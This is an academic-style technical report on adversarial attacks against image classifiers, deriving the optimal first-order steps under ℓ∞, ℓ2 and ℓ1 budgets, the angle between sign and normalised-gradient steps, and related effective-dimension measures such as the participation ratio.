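# The angle between gradient-sign and normalised-gradient attacks, and why attacks under different norms break different inputs

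## What do different norms let an attacker change, and which step is best under each?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes in an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, computes a score for every class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In the best-known demonstration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet had classified correctly. According to OpenAI's description, the network then classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern changed no number in the image by more than 0.007, which is about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file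 can record.

The pattern comes from the loss, a number that is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability and high when it does not. After training has adjusted the model's parameters to lower the loss, an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. To choose the change, the attacker uses the input gradient g, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each of the input's d coordinates increases. An attacker with full access to the model can compute g by backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training.

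The change must be limited, because an attacker who could change anything could replace the panda with a real gibbon. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public benchmark of classifiers that resist attack, uses the standard formulation. A perturbation δ succeeds if its size under a chosen norm is at most a budget ε and the classifier's top class for x + δ differs from the correct class of x. Researchers pick ε small enough that the correct answer should stay the same.

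### Three norms and their balls

A norm measures the size of a vector, and this report uses three. The ℓ∞ norm, or maximum norm, is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The perturbations within a budget ε form a "ball" whose shape depends on the norm. With two coordinates, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, the ℓ2 ball a disc and the ℓ1 ball a square standing on one corner. With three, they are a cube, a solid sphere and an octahedron, whose higher-dimensional version is called a cross-polytope. At a corner of the cube every coordinate has changed by exactly ε, while at a corner of the cross-polytope one coordinate has changed by ε and the rest are unchanged.

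The norm determines which changes count as small. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) describes the ℓ∞ limit as suited to changing all features by a tiny amount and the ℓ1 limit as suited to changing only a few. The ℓ2 limit permits either, with a different trade-off between the number of features changed and the size of each change. None of the three models human vision faithfully, and Croce and colleagues treat resistance to small ℓp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

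### The best small step

Over a short distance the loss is close to a linear function of the input:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The attacker's problem is then to make g·δ as large as possible without leaving the ball.

Under ℓ∞ the limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one, and it then contributes ε|gᵢ|. Together these choices give the gradient-sign step, ε·sign(g), and the terms add up to a gain of ε‖g‖₁. The step depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries, so a coordinate that barely affects the loss changes by as much as the most influential one.

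An ℓ2 limit of ε applies to all the coordinates together, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others. The product g·δ equals ‖g‖2 times ‖δ‖2 times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when δ points along g and has length ε. This is the normalised-gradient step, ε·g/‖g‖2, which changes each coordinate in proportion to its gradient entry and has a gain of ε‖g‖2.

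Under ℓ1, each unit of budget used on coordinate i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the best step puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ| and gains ε‖g‖∞. If several coordinates tie, any division of the budget among them works equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes. In practice, a single pixel soon reaches the limit of its valid range. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) describes a stronger variant that divides the budget evenly among the top k coordinates and skips any that would leave the range.

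The three gains are cases of one formula. For any p from 1 to ∞, let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1; the ℓq norm is then the dual of the ℓp norm. Hölder's inequality states that g·δ is never more than ‖g‖q·‖δ‖p. No perturbation within an ℓp budget ε can therefore gain more than ε‖g‖q to first order. To show that one of them does gain this much, take

δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ|/‖g‖q)^(q−1).

Because p(q−1) = q, the p-th powers of the |δᵢ| add up to ε^p, so the step uses its whole budget. Its inner product with g is ε·Σ|gᵢ|^q/‖g‖_q^(q−1), which equals ε‖g‖_q. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) derives the same step with Lagrange multipliers. The exponent q − 1 is 0 when p = ∞, which leaves only the signs of the gradient, and 1 when p = 2, which gives a step along the gradient. Letting p fall to 1 gives the ℓ1 step in the limit.

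As an example, the table gives the best step under each norm for the gradient g = (6, −3, 2) and a budget of 0.1. The gradient's norms are ‖g‖1 = 11, ‖g‖2 = 7 and ‖g‖∞ = 6.

| Norm of the budget | Best step for ε = 0.1 | First-order gain | Euclidean length of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.173 |
| ℓ2 | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

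The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on ε. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step and the normalised-gradient step each come within an error of order ε² of the best possible attack under their own norm. This guarantee applies to very small budgets. For budgets used in practice, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, concede that higher-order terms could dominate, but their experiments suggest that the first-order term usually outweighs them. However, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient, and the correlation with the gradient weakened as the budget grew. The first-order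 step is therefore a good guide to where the loss rises fastest at the input, but it is less reliable for finding the highest loss in the whole ball.

### Where the two steps came from

The sign step dates from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, who named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Their reason for the maximum norm was the precision of the data: a classifier ought not to respond to changes smaller than the sensor or the file format can register, and that is a limit on each coordinate separately. They started from a linear model with weights w. A perturbation ε·sign(w) shifts its output by ε‖w‖1, or εmn for n weights of average size m. The shift grows with the number of inputs although no single input changes by more than ε. (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later corrected the rate for neural networks. Typical weights shrink as a layer gets more inputs, so the vulnerability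 grows with √d and not with d.)

For a linear classifier, the sign step (FGSM) is exactly the worst-case perturbation under ℓ∞. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues also applied it to a maxout network, a type of neural network, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. The success of such a simple step was their main evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly around their inputs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works.

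The normalised-gradient step is older. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used it to attack digit classifiers and detectors of malicious PDF files. The algorithm moves the input a fixed distance along a unit vector aligned with the gradient. If this takes the input further from the original than allowed, the algorithm brings it back to the boundary of the allowed region. The gradient is that of the classifier's score, combined with an optional term that pulls the attack towards regions with many legitimate examples, and the distance measure depends on the application. The method is therefore a precursor of today's ℓ2 attack but not quite identical to it.

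Explicit pairings of step and norm first appeared in 2015. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) listed the best perturbations under ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and noted that the ℓ∞ one was Goodfellow's method. Lyu and colleagues did the same in their general formula, and preferred p = 2 because a penalty on ‖g‖1 treats some directions of the gradient differently from others. The single ℓ2 step was later called "Fast Gradient L2", a name that *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) traces to Kurakin and colleagues.

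### Repeated steps and adversarial training

A single step uses only the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient before each and returning to the allowed ball whenever a step leaves it. For ℓ∞, each step follows the signs of the gradient, and PGD returns to the ball by clipping every coordinate to within ε of its original value. For ℓ2, each step follows the normalised gradient, and PGD returns to the ball by shrinking the perturbation to length ε. Mądry and colleagues, who made PGD the standard attack, started each run at a random point in the ball. They used signs partly because this makes the step size easier to choose.

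Adversarial training uses such attacks as a defence. Mądry and colleagues defined its goal as finding the model parameters that minimise the average loss when each training example receives the perturbation within the budget that most increases its loss. PGD approximates this worst-case perturbation, and ordinary training on the attacked inputs then reduces the average loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM and to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, which found adversarial examples that the one-step attack missed.

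Taking seven attack steps requires seven gradient computations before each update of the model, whereas training on single FGSM steps, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done, requires only one. They gave equal weight to clean and attacked inputs, and the maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. By the gain formula, an attack of size ε adds about ε‖g‖q to the loss, so for small ε, training on attacked inputs is the same as penalising the dual norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that FGSM training penalises ‖g‖1 and that training on ℓ2 steps amounts to double backpropagation, a method from 1991.

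### Why equal budgets are not equally strong

If no coordinate of the gradient is zero, a sign step changes all d coordinates by ε, so its Euclidean length is ε√d. A normalised-gradient (ℓ2) step with the same ε has length ε. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, emphasise how quickly the two lengths diverge as inputs grow. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072 and the sign step is about 55 times as long. With ε = 8/255, an ℓ2 step spread evenly over the image would change each value by about a seventh of one 8-bit level, and saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round that change away.

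For this reason researchers set a separate budget for each norm. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench fixes ε∞ = 8/255 and ε2 = 0.5. The sign step then has length 8/255 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74, still about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. A sign step of length 0.5 would need an ℓ∞ budget of only 2.3/255. However, the ℓ2 budget would let an attacker change a single colour value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Sign steps are longer still on larger images. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 on colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, and gives the worst-case Euclidean length as about 5.

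One common conversion sets the ℓp budget to ε∞·d^(1/p), the ℓp size of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by ε∞. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* uses this rule, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend it because it keeps the typical change per pixel the same across norms. For CIFAR-10 and ε∞ = 8/255, it gives ε2 ≈ 1.74 and ε1 ≈ 96. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues came close to the rule without stating it. When tuning adversarial training on 28 × 28 images of digits, they searched ℓ∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.1 and ℓ2 budgets from 1 to 3. The rule converts that ℓ∞ range to an ℓ2 range of 1.4 to 2.8, because √d is 28.

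The conversion also reverses the ranking in the table above. With equal ε, the ℓ∞ attack had the largest gain, 1.1 against 0.7 for ℓ2 and 0.6 for ℓ1. With converted budgets of 0.1, 0.173 and 0.3, the gains are 1.1, 1.21 and 1.8, because the larger ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls now contain the whole ℓ∞ cube. A third convention gives the sign step and the normalised-gradient step the same Euclidean length. The normalised-gradient step then has the larger first-order gain, because it is the best step of that length. Huang and colleagues compared the two this way on a digit classifier, with lengths from 0 to 4, and the normalised-gradient step reduced accuracy significantly more than the sign step.

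RobustBench's budgets follow none of these conventions. They give first-order loss increases of (8/255)·‖g‖1 for the ℓ∞ attack and 0.5·‖g‖2 for the ℓ2 attack. Which attack raises the loss more on a given image therefore depends on the ratio ‖g‖1/‖g‖2, which also determines the angle between the two steps.

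## How is the angle between the two steps computed?

The cosine of the angle θ between the two steps is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Write the steps as δ∞ = ε∞·sign(g) and δ2 = ε2·g/‖g‖2, and assume for now that no entry of g is zero. A number times its own sign is its absolute value, so

δ∞·δ2 = (ε∞ε2/‖g‖2)·Σ sign(gᵢ)gᵢ = (ε∞ε2/‖g‖2)·Σ|gᵢ| = ε∞ε2·‖g‖1/‖g‖2.

Dividing by the two lengths, ε∞√d and ε2, gives

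cos θ = ‖g‖1/(√d·‖g‖2).

The budgets cancel, so the angle depends only on the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by a constant, reordering its entries or flipping their signs does not change the angle. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) derived the formula in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* to argue for replacing the sign step. Mehouachi and Jabari use it in their account of why low-compute adversarial training fails.

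For g = (4, −2, 1, 1), the absolute values add up to ‖g‖1 = 8. The squares add up to 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22, so ‖g‖2 = √22 ≈ 4.690. Since d = 4, √d is 2, and cos θ = 8/(2 × 4.690) ≈ 0.853. The angle is about 31.5°.

The formula has a second form that is easier to interpret. Let μ be the mean of the absolute values |gᵢ| and σ their standard deviation. Then ‖g‖1 = dμ and ‖g‖2² = d(μ² + σ²), which gives cos θ = μ/√(μ² + σ²) and therefore

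tan θ = σ/μ.

The angle thus measures how unevenly the gradient's size is distributed over the coordinates. In the example, the absolute values 4, 2, 1 and 1 have mean 2 and standard deviation √1.5 ≈ 1.225. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives 0.612, the tangent of 31.5°.

### The smallest and largest possible angles

The vector sign(g) points from the centre of the ℓ∞ cube to one of its 2^d corners, and no other corner is closer to g in direction. The angle is therefore smallest when g points straight at a corner and largest when g lies along an axis.

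The second form of the formula proves the first half of this. Since σ² cannot be negative, cos θ is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when σ = 0, that is, when all the entries have the same absolute value. (Cheng and colleagues ask for identical values, but the signs may differ: (2, −2, 2) has an angle of zero.) For the other half, square the ℓ1 norm:

‖g‖1² = Σgᵢ² + 2·Σ|gᵢ||gⱼ| ≥ ‖g‖2²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs i < j. Hence cos θ is at least 1/√d. Equality requires every product of two different entries to be zero, so only one entry can be non-zero. A gradient without exact zeros can come as close to this bound as one likes but cannot reach it. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) puts both bounds in one line: d‖g‖2² ≥ ‖g‖1² ≥ ‖g‖2².

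The largest possible angle grows with the number of coordinates, from 45° for two to 54.7° for three and 60° for four. It is 89.0° for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 89.85° for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. It never reaches 90°, because the sign step always has a positive inner product with the gradient. An angle of 31.5° is therefore about half the maximum in four dimensions but about a third of the maximum for a CIFAR-10 image. Judging whether the angle is unusual requires a baseline, which neither fraction provides.

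### What angle does a random gradient give?

Suppose that the entries of g are independent draws from one distribution, and let X be such a draw. As d grows, the mean of the |gᵢ| approaches the expected value E|X| and the mean of the gᵢ² approaches E[X²], by the law of large numbers. The cosine therefore approaches

E|X|/√E[X²].

For a uniform distribution between −a and a, E|X| = a/2 and E[X²] = a²/3, so the cosine is √3/2 and the angle is 30°. For a Gaussian with standard deviation s, E|X| = s√(2/π) and E[X²] = s², so the cosine is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 and the angle is 37.1°. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. If its scale is b, then E|X| = b and E[X²] = 2b², so the cosine is 1/√2 and the angle is 45°.

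*The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017) showed that the Gaussian case also covers a vector that points in a uniformly random direction. Anderson and Berg studied why a neural network still works when every weight is rounded to +1 or −1, which is the same as taking signs. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so they considered 37° a very small angle. They also trained such a network on CIFAR-10 and measured the angles between its binary weights and the continuous weights from which they were derived. In the higher layers, the angles were close to 37°, though slightly and systematically larger.

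For any finite number of coordinates d, Anderson and Berg give the exact mean of the cosine as √(d/π)·Γ(d/2)/Γ((d+1)/2), where Γ is the gamma function. For d = 4 this is 0.849, which corresponds to 31.9°, so the gradient (4, −2, 1, 1) is about as uneven as four random numbers usually are. In high dimension the cosine varies very little between draws, with a variance of approximately (1 − 3/π)/d. (Anderson and Berg print (1 − 1/π)/d because of a sign error in an expansion.) For d = 3,072 the angle has a standard deviation of about 0.4°. The angle will vary more for real input gradients, because the entries for neighbouring pixels tend to be related rather than independent.

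Gradients concentrated in a few coordinates give much larger angles. If k of the d entries have the same absolute value a and the rest are tiny, then ‖g‖1 ≈ ka and ‖g‖2 ≈ a√k, so cos θ ≈ √(k/d). With k = 30 and d = 3,072, the angle is about 84°.

| Gradient with d = 3,072 | cos θ | θ |
|---|---|---|
| All entries equal in absolute value | 1 | 0° |
| Independent uniform entries | 0.866 | 30° |
| Independent Gaussian entries | 0.798 | 37.1° |
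| Independent Laplace entries | 0.707 | 45° |
| 768 equal entries, the rest tiny | 0.5 | 60° |
| 30 equal entries, the rest tiny | 0.099 | 84.3° |
| One large entry, the rest tiny | 0.018 | 89.0° |

A gradient without any structure thus gives an angle of 37°, so this angle is no evidence that the classifier relies on a small set of pixels, even though it may look like a substantial disagreement between the two attacks. The angle does not identify the distribution of the gradient's entries either, because a gradient with 1,956 equal entries and 1,116 tiny ones would also give 37.1°.

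### Zeros and near-zeros

The derivation assumed that no entry of g is zero. Exact zeros can occur, for instance when a pixel affects the loss only through units of the network that are switched off for that input. Numerical libraries usually define sign(0) as 0, as do Cheng and colleagues, so the sign step leaves these coordinates unchanged. The step's length then falls from ε∞√d to ε∞√n, where n is the number of non-zero entries, and the cosine becomes ‖g‖1/(√n·‖g‖2). Cheng and colleagues write the formula this way, then assume there are no zeros and set n = d. Mehouachi and Jabari use d for the input dimension in their main text, but a proof in their supplement describes it as "the number of non-zero components", which is the same only when the gradient has no zeros.

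The difference can be large. Adding twelve zeros to the example gives g = (4, −2, 1, 1, 0, …, 0) and d = 16. Counting only the non-zero entries leaves the angle at 31.5°, while counting all sixteen gives cos θ = 8/(4 × 4.690) ≈ 0.426 and an angle of 64.8°.

Replacing each zero with 10⁻⁹ barely changes the norms, but it gives every entry a sign again, so the sign step changes all sixteen coordinates by the full ε∞. The angle rises from 31.5° to 64.8° under the non-zero count. With 30 equal entries and 3,042 exact zeros, the same replacement raises the angle from 0° to 84.3°. Rounding can have this effect in practice, because two contributions to a gradient entry that cancel on paper may leave a small remainder in floating-point arithmetic. Whether they do can depend on the hardware or the order of the additions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial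 Attacks*, mention 10⁻⁹ as an example of how small gradient values can be.

The jump reflects a real change in the step, but to first order that change does not affect the attack, because changing a coordinate with zero gradient neither raises nor lowers the loss. The version with √d is steadier because it treats a gradient coordinate of 0 almost the same as one of 10⁻⁹. It gives the angle to a sign vector that assigns +1 or −1 to every coordinate, including the zeros. Anderson and Berg's rounding produces such a vector by assigning −1 to zeros.

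Stronger noise has the opposite effect on a concentrated gradient, because it fills in the small entries. Mehouachi and Jabari analyse the effect of adding independent noise, uniform between −M and M, to each entry. An entry larger than M in absolute value keeps the same expected absolute value, while a smaller one gains (M − |gᵢ|)²/(2M) on average. If enough entries are small compared with the noise, ‖g‖1/‖g‖2 rises and the angle falls, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. For the gradient with 30 entries of size 1 and the rest zero, with all 3,072 coordinates counted, noise with M = 0.01 lowers the angle from 84.3° to about 81°, and noise with M = 0.1 lowers it to about 59°. Noise weaker than every entry slightly raises the angle on average. Low-precision arithmetic could therefore make a concentrated gradient look more evenly spread than it is, if its errors are large enough.

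### Measuring the angle over a dataset

These points lead to a short procedure:

1. Compute the gradient separately for each input, with the network in evaluation mode and in at least 32-bit precision. Differentiate with respect to the pixel values that the budget limits. Many networks first rescale each colour channel, and a gradient with respect to the rescaled values can have a different angle.
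2. Record ‖g‖1, ‖g‖2 and the share z of entries that are exactly zero. An input whose whole gradient is zero has no angle, so count such inputs separately.
3. Compute θ with √d. Dividing the cosine by √(1 − z) gives the version for non-zero entries, so readers who know z can convert one into the other.
4. Only then summarise, for example with the median and quartiles of θ.

Averaging the gradients before computing the angle would give a different and often misleading answer. Consider four inputs with the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). With all coordinates counted, each has an angle of 60°, the maximum for d = 4. Their average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which has an angle of 0° because it weights all four coordinates equally, even though each input depends on only one. Averaging the loss over a batch does not cause this problem in evaluation mode, because it only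 multiplies each input's gradient by the same constant, which leaves the angle unchanged.

### Values on trained networks

Much of the published evidence on this ratio concerns a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, studied a training method that updates every weight by the sign of its gradient entry, so that machines training a network together need to exchange only one bit per weight. They defined the "density" of a vector v as

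φ(v) = ‖v‖1²/(d‖v‖2²),

which is cos²θ. It ranges from 1/d for a vector with one non-zero entry to 1 for a vector whose entries are all equally large, and for a Gaussian vector it is about 2/π ≈ 0.64. Their theory favours ordinary gradient descent when the gradient is much sparser than the noise in it and the curvature of the loss. When the gradient is about as dense as these, sign descent may converge as fast or faster.

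To find out which case applies, Bernstein and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and computed the exact gradient over the whole dataset at the start of every epoch. The gradient and its noise were both dense throughout training, with densities of the same order. Gradients were also dense at initialisation for a range of other datasets and architectures. Averaging over the data suits an optimiser, which applies one averaged gradient to the weights, whereas an attacker computes a new step for every input.

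*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) uses the same measure to compare sign descent with normalised gradient descent, the weight-space counterparts of the two attack steps. It cites later evidence that ‖g‖1/‖g‖2 stays close to order √d during training. This rules out gradients concentrated in a fixed handful of weights regardless of network size, but it does not determine the angle, since constant angles of 37° and 80° would both satisfy the condition.

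Zhang and colleagues directly compared input gradients with their sign vectors. They averaged the class scores of three networks (Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At the first step of an attack on 1,000 images, the average cosine between the gradient and its sign vector was 0.64, which corresponds to an angle of 50.2°. The average of the individual angles cannot be larger than this, because the arccosine is concave for positive cosines.

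An angle near 50° is clearly larger than the 37° of a Gaussian gradient and somewhat larger than the 45° of a Laplace gradient, but far smaller than the 84° of a gradient that depends on 30 pixels. By the formula for k equal entries, a gradient spread evenly over about 41% of the coordinates would give the same angle. Single networks may well give larger angles than this ensemble, since adding the gradients of several networks tends to even out their differences.

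## What does the angle say about effective input dimension?

A gradient with k equal entries and otherwise tiny ones gives cos θ ≈ √(k/d). Solving for k turns any angle into a number of coordinates, d·cos²θ. By the formula for θ, this number is

PR1 = (‖g‖1/‖g‖2)², so cos θ = √(PR1/d).

Mehouachi and Jabari use PR1 as the effective dimension of the gradient. PR1 is d times Bernstein and colleagues' density, so it ranges from 1 for a single non-zero entry to d for entries of equal absolute value. For g = (4, −2, 1, 1), it is 8²/22 ≈ 2.91. All four entries are non-zero, but the angle is the same as if 2.91 of them had equal absolute value and the rest were zero, if the number of entries could be fractional.

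### The participation ratio in physics

The name PR1 comes from the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how far an electron spreads through a material. Quantum mechanics assigns the electron an amplitude xᵢ at each site i, and the probability of finding it there is proportional to xᵢ². The participation ratio is

PR = (Σxᵢ²)²/Σxᵢ⁴.

If k sites have the same amplitude a and the rest have zero amplitude, PR is (ka²)²/(ka⁴) = k. For the example gradient, PR is 22²/(256 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 484/274 ≈ 1.77, which is less than the PR1 value of 2.91.

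PR/d is the squared cosine of the angle between the vector of squared gradient entries and a vector of ones, while PR1/d uses the absolute values instead. Squaring widens the gap between large and small entries, so PR gives small entries less weight. Suppose a CIFAR-10 gradient has 30 entries of size 1 and 3,042 entries of size 0.01. The small entries make up only 1% of Σgᵢ² but half of Σ|gᵢ|. PR is about 31, barely more than the number of large entries, whereas PR1 is about 120. PR1 is more relevant for a sign step because half of that step's first-order gain comes from the small entries.

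### What PR1 counts

Let ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖1 be the share of coordinate i in the sum of absolute values. Then Σρᵢ² = ‖g‖2²/‖g‖1², and therefore

PR1 = 1/Σρᵢ².

In the example, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their squares add up to 0.344, so PR1 is 1/0.344 ≈ 2.91. If someone draws two coordinates independently, choosing coordinate i with probability ρᵢ each time, Σρᵢ² is the probability of drawing the same coordinate twice. With k equal shares that probability is 1/k, so PR1 is the number of equal shares that would give the same probability of a repeat.

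Other fields use the same "effective number". Ecologists apply it to the shares of species in a habitat, where it is the inverse of Simpson's index. Economists apply it to the market shares of firms, where it is the inverse of the Herfindahl index, Σρᵢ². A market with an index of 0.344 is as concentrated as one with 2.91 equal firms.

PR and PR1 also belong to one family. Take the squared-gradient shares wᵢ = gᵢ²/‖g‖2², which add up to 1, and define the effective number of order α as

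N_α = (Σwᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)).

The logarithm of N_α is the Rényi entropy of order α. For α = 2 the formula gives 1/Σwᵢ², which is PR. For α = 1/2 it gives (Σ√wᵢ)², which is PR1 because √wᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖2. N_α never increases with α, since higher orders give more weight to the largest shares. The example gradient has N₀ = 4 (the number of non-zero entries), N_1/2 ≈ 2.91, N₁ ≈ 2.28 (the limit as α → 1, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy), N₂ ≈ 1.77 and N_∞ ≈ 1.38.

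It follows that PR never exceeds PR1, which Hölder's inequality also proves directly. Writing gᵢ² as |gᵢ|^(2/3)·|gᵢ|^(4/3) gives (Σgᵢ²)³ ≤ (Σ|gᵢ|)²·Σgᵢ⁴, and dividing both sides by Σgᵢ²·Σgᵢ⁴ gives PR ≤ PR1. They are equal only if all non-zero entries have the same absolute value. Mehouachi and Jabari also compute the Shannon entropy of the shares ρᵢ and use it to choose a norm for training.

Hoyer's sparsity measure, which Patrik Hoyer proposed in 2004 for a method of factorising matrices, rescales the same ratio of norms to run from 0 to 1:

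(√d − ‖g‖1/‖g‖2)/(√d − 1) = √d(1 − cos θ)/(√d − 1).

For a fixed d, it is a linear function of cos θ. It equals 0 when all entries have the same absolute value, 1 when only one is non-zero, and 0.29 for the example gradient.

| Gradient with d = 3,072 | θ | PR1 | PR | Hoyer's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries equal in absolute value | 0° | 3,072 | 3,072 | 0 |
| Independent uniform entries | 30° | 2,304 | 1,707 | 0.14 |
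| Independent Gaussian entries | 37.1° | 1,956 | 1,024 | 0.21 |
| Independent Laplace entries | 45° | 1,536 | 512 | 0.30 |
| 30 entries of 1, the rest 0.01 | 78.6° | 120 | 31 | 0.82 |
| 30 equal entries, the rest tiny | 84.3° | 30 | 30 | 0.92 |
| One large entry, the rest tiny | 89.0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has coordinates, also uses the ratio ‖x‖1²/‖x‖2². Reconstruction works if only a few coordinates matter, but a little noise makes every coordinate non-zero, so a count of non-zero entries is useless in practice. The ratio is a stable substitute that never exceeds the count. Researchers call it "effective sparsity", although a larger value means a less sparse signal.

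### Pixels, frequencies and single inputs

PR1 depends on the coordinate system, because rotating the axes preserves ‖g‖2 but changes ‖g‖1. For a four-pixel image with the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1), PR1 is 4. If we instead describe the image by its overall brightness and three patterns of contrast, the same gradient becomes (2, 0, 0, 0), with a PR1 of 1, because the loss responds only to brightness. Conversely, a gradient that lies on one pixel spreads over all four of the new coordinates. A random rotation of a high-dimensional space would make almost any gradient look Gaussian, with an angle near 37° and a PR1 near 0.64d.

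A gradient cannot be concentrated in both pixels and patterns, however. Let ĝ be the gradient in a system of d patterns, each of which weights every pixel value by +1/√d or −1/√d. No entry of ĝ can then exceed ‖g‖1/√d in absolute value. Since the change of coordinates preserves Euclidean length,

‖g‖2² = Σĝᵢ² ≤ ‖ĝ‖∞·‖ĝ‖1 ≤ ‖g‖1·‖ĝ‖1/√d.

Rearranging and squaring shows that the product of the two effective dimensions is at least d. A CIFAR-10 gradient that depends on 30 pixel values must therefore have an effective dimension of at least 102 in such patterns.

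Pixel values are the right coordinates for the angle between the two attacks because the ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel value separately. A low PR1 in these coordinates shows that the loss at an input responds mainly to a few pixel values. It does not show that the network uses few features, since one feature, such as overall brightness, can involve every pixel.

PR1 also describes the gradient at a single input, so it does not measure how many directions a network uses over a whole dataset. Measuring that requires comparing gradients between inputs. In the earlier averaging example, the four one-pixel gradients each have a PR1 of 1 but together span four dimensions. Conversely, the gradient of a two-class linear classifier with equal weights on all pixels has a PR1 of d at every input, but all of these gradients lie on one line.

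Research on adversarial examples also uses "dimension" for at least three other quantities. Each can be large when PR1 is small.

### How many orthogonal directions fool a model?

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. They suspected that each model has so many adversarial directions that those of two models are likely to overlap. To count these directions, they looked for the largest set of mutually orthogonal perturbations that each have Euclidean length at most ε and, to first order, raise the loss by at least γ.

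The maximum has a simple formula. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of g along orthogonal directions add up to at most ‖g‖2². Each perturbation needs a component of at least γ/ε, so at most (ε‖g‖2/γ)² of them can exist, and never more than d. To reach this limit (rounded down to a whole number k), one rotates the axes until k of them share the gradient equally. Each of these k axes then has a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient. (The paper prints one ratio in this calculation upside down. Its lemma implies that the count rises with ε and ‖g‖2 and falls with γ.)

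The number of orthogonal adversarial directions therefore depends on how far the normalised-gradient step overshoots the loss increase needed to fool the model. If the step raises the loss by five times the amount needed, 25 orthogonal directions are each enough to fool the model. The number doesn't depend on how the gradient is distributed over the pixels, so a gradient with a PR1 of 1 can have as many adversarial directions as one with a PR1 of d.

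The experiments used 28 × 28 images of digits and an ℓ2 budget of 5. Since the required γ was unknown, Tramèr and colleagues tried several values for each image and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations. On a fully connected network, they found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. On average, 24.87 of the directions also fooled a second, deeper network. Random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the directions span fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. With two convolutional networks, the averages fell to 15.18 directions found and 2.24 that transferred.

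They also tested malware detectors, whose input is 1,000 yes-or-no features of a program. They searched for separate sets of at most ten features, each of which changed the verdict when flipped. They found 42 sets on average, 22 of which also fooled a second detector, but did not check whether the altered programs still worked as before.

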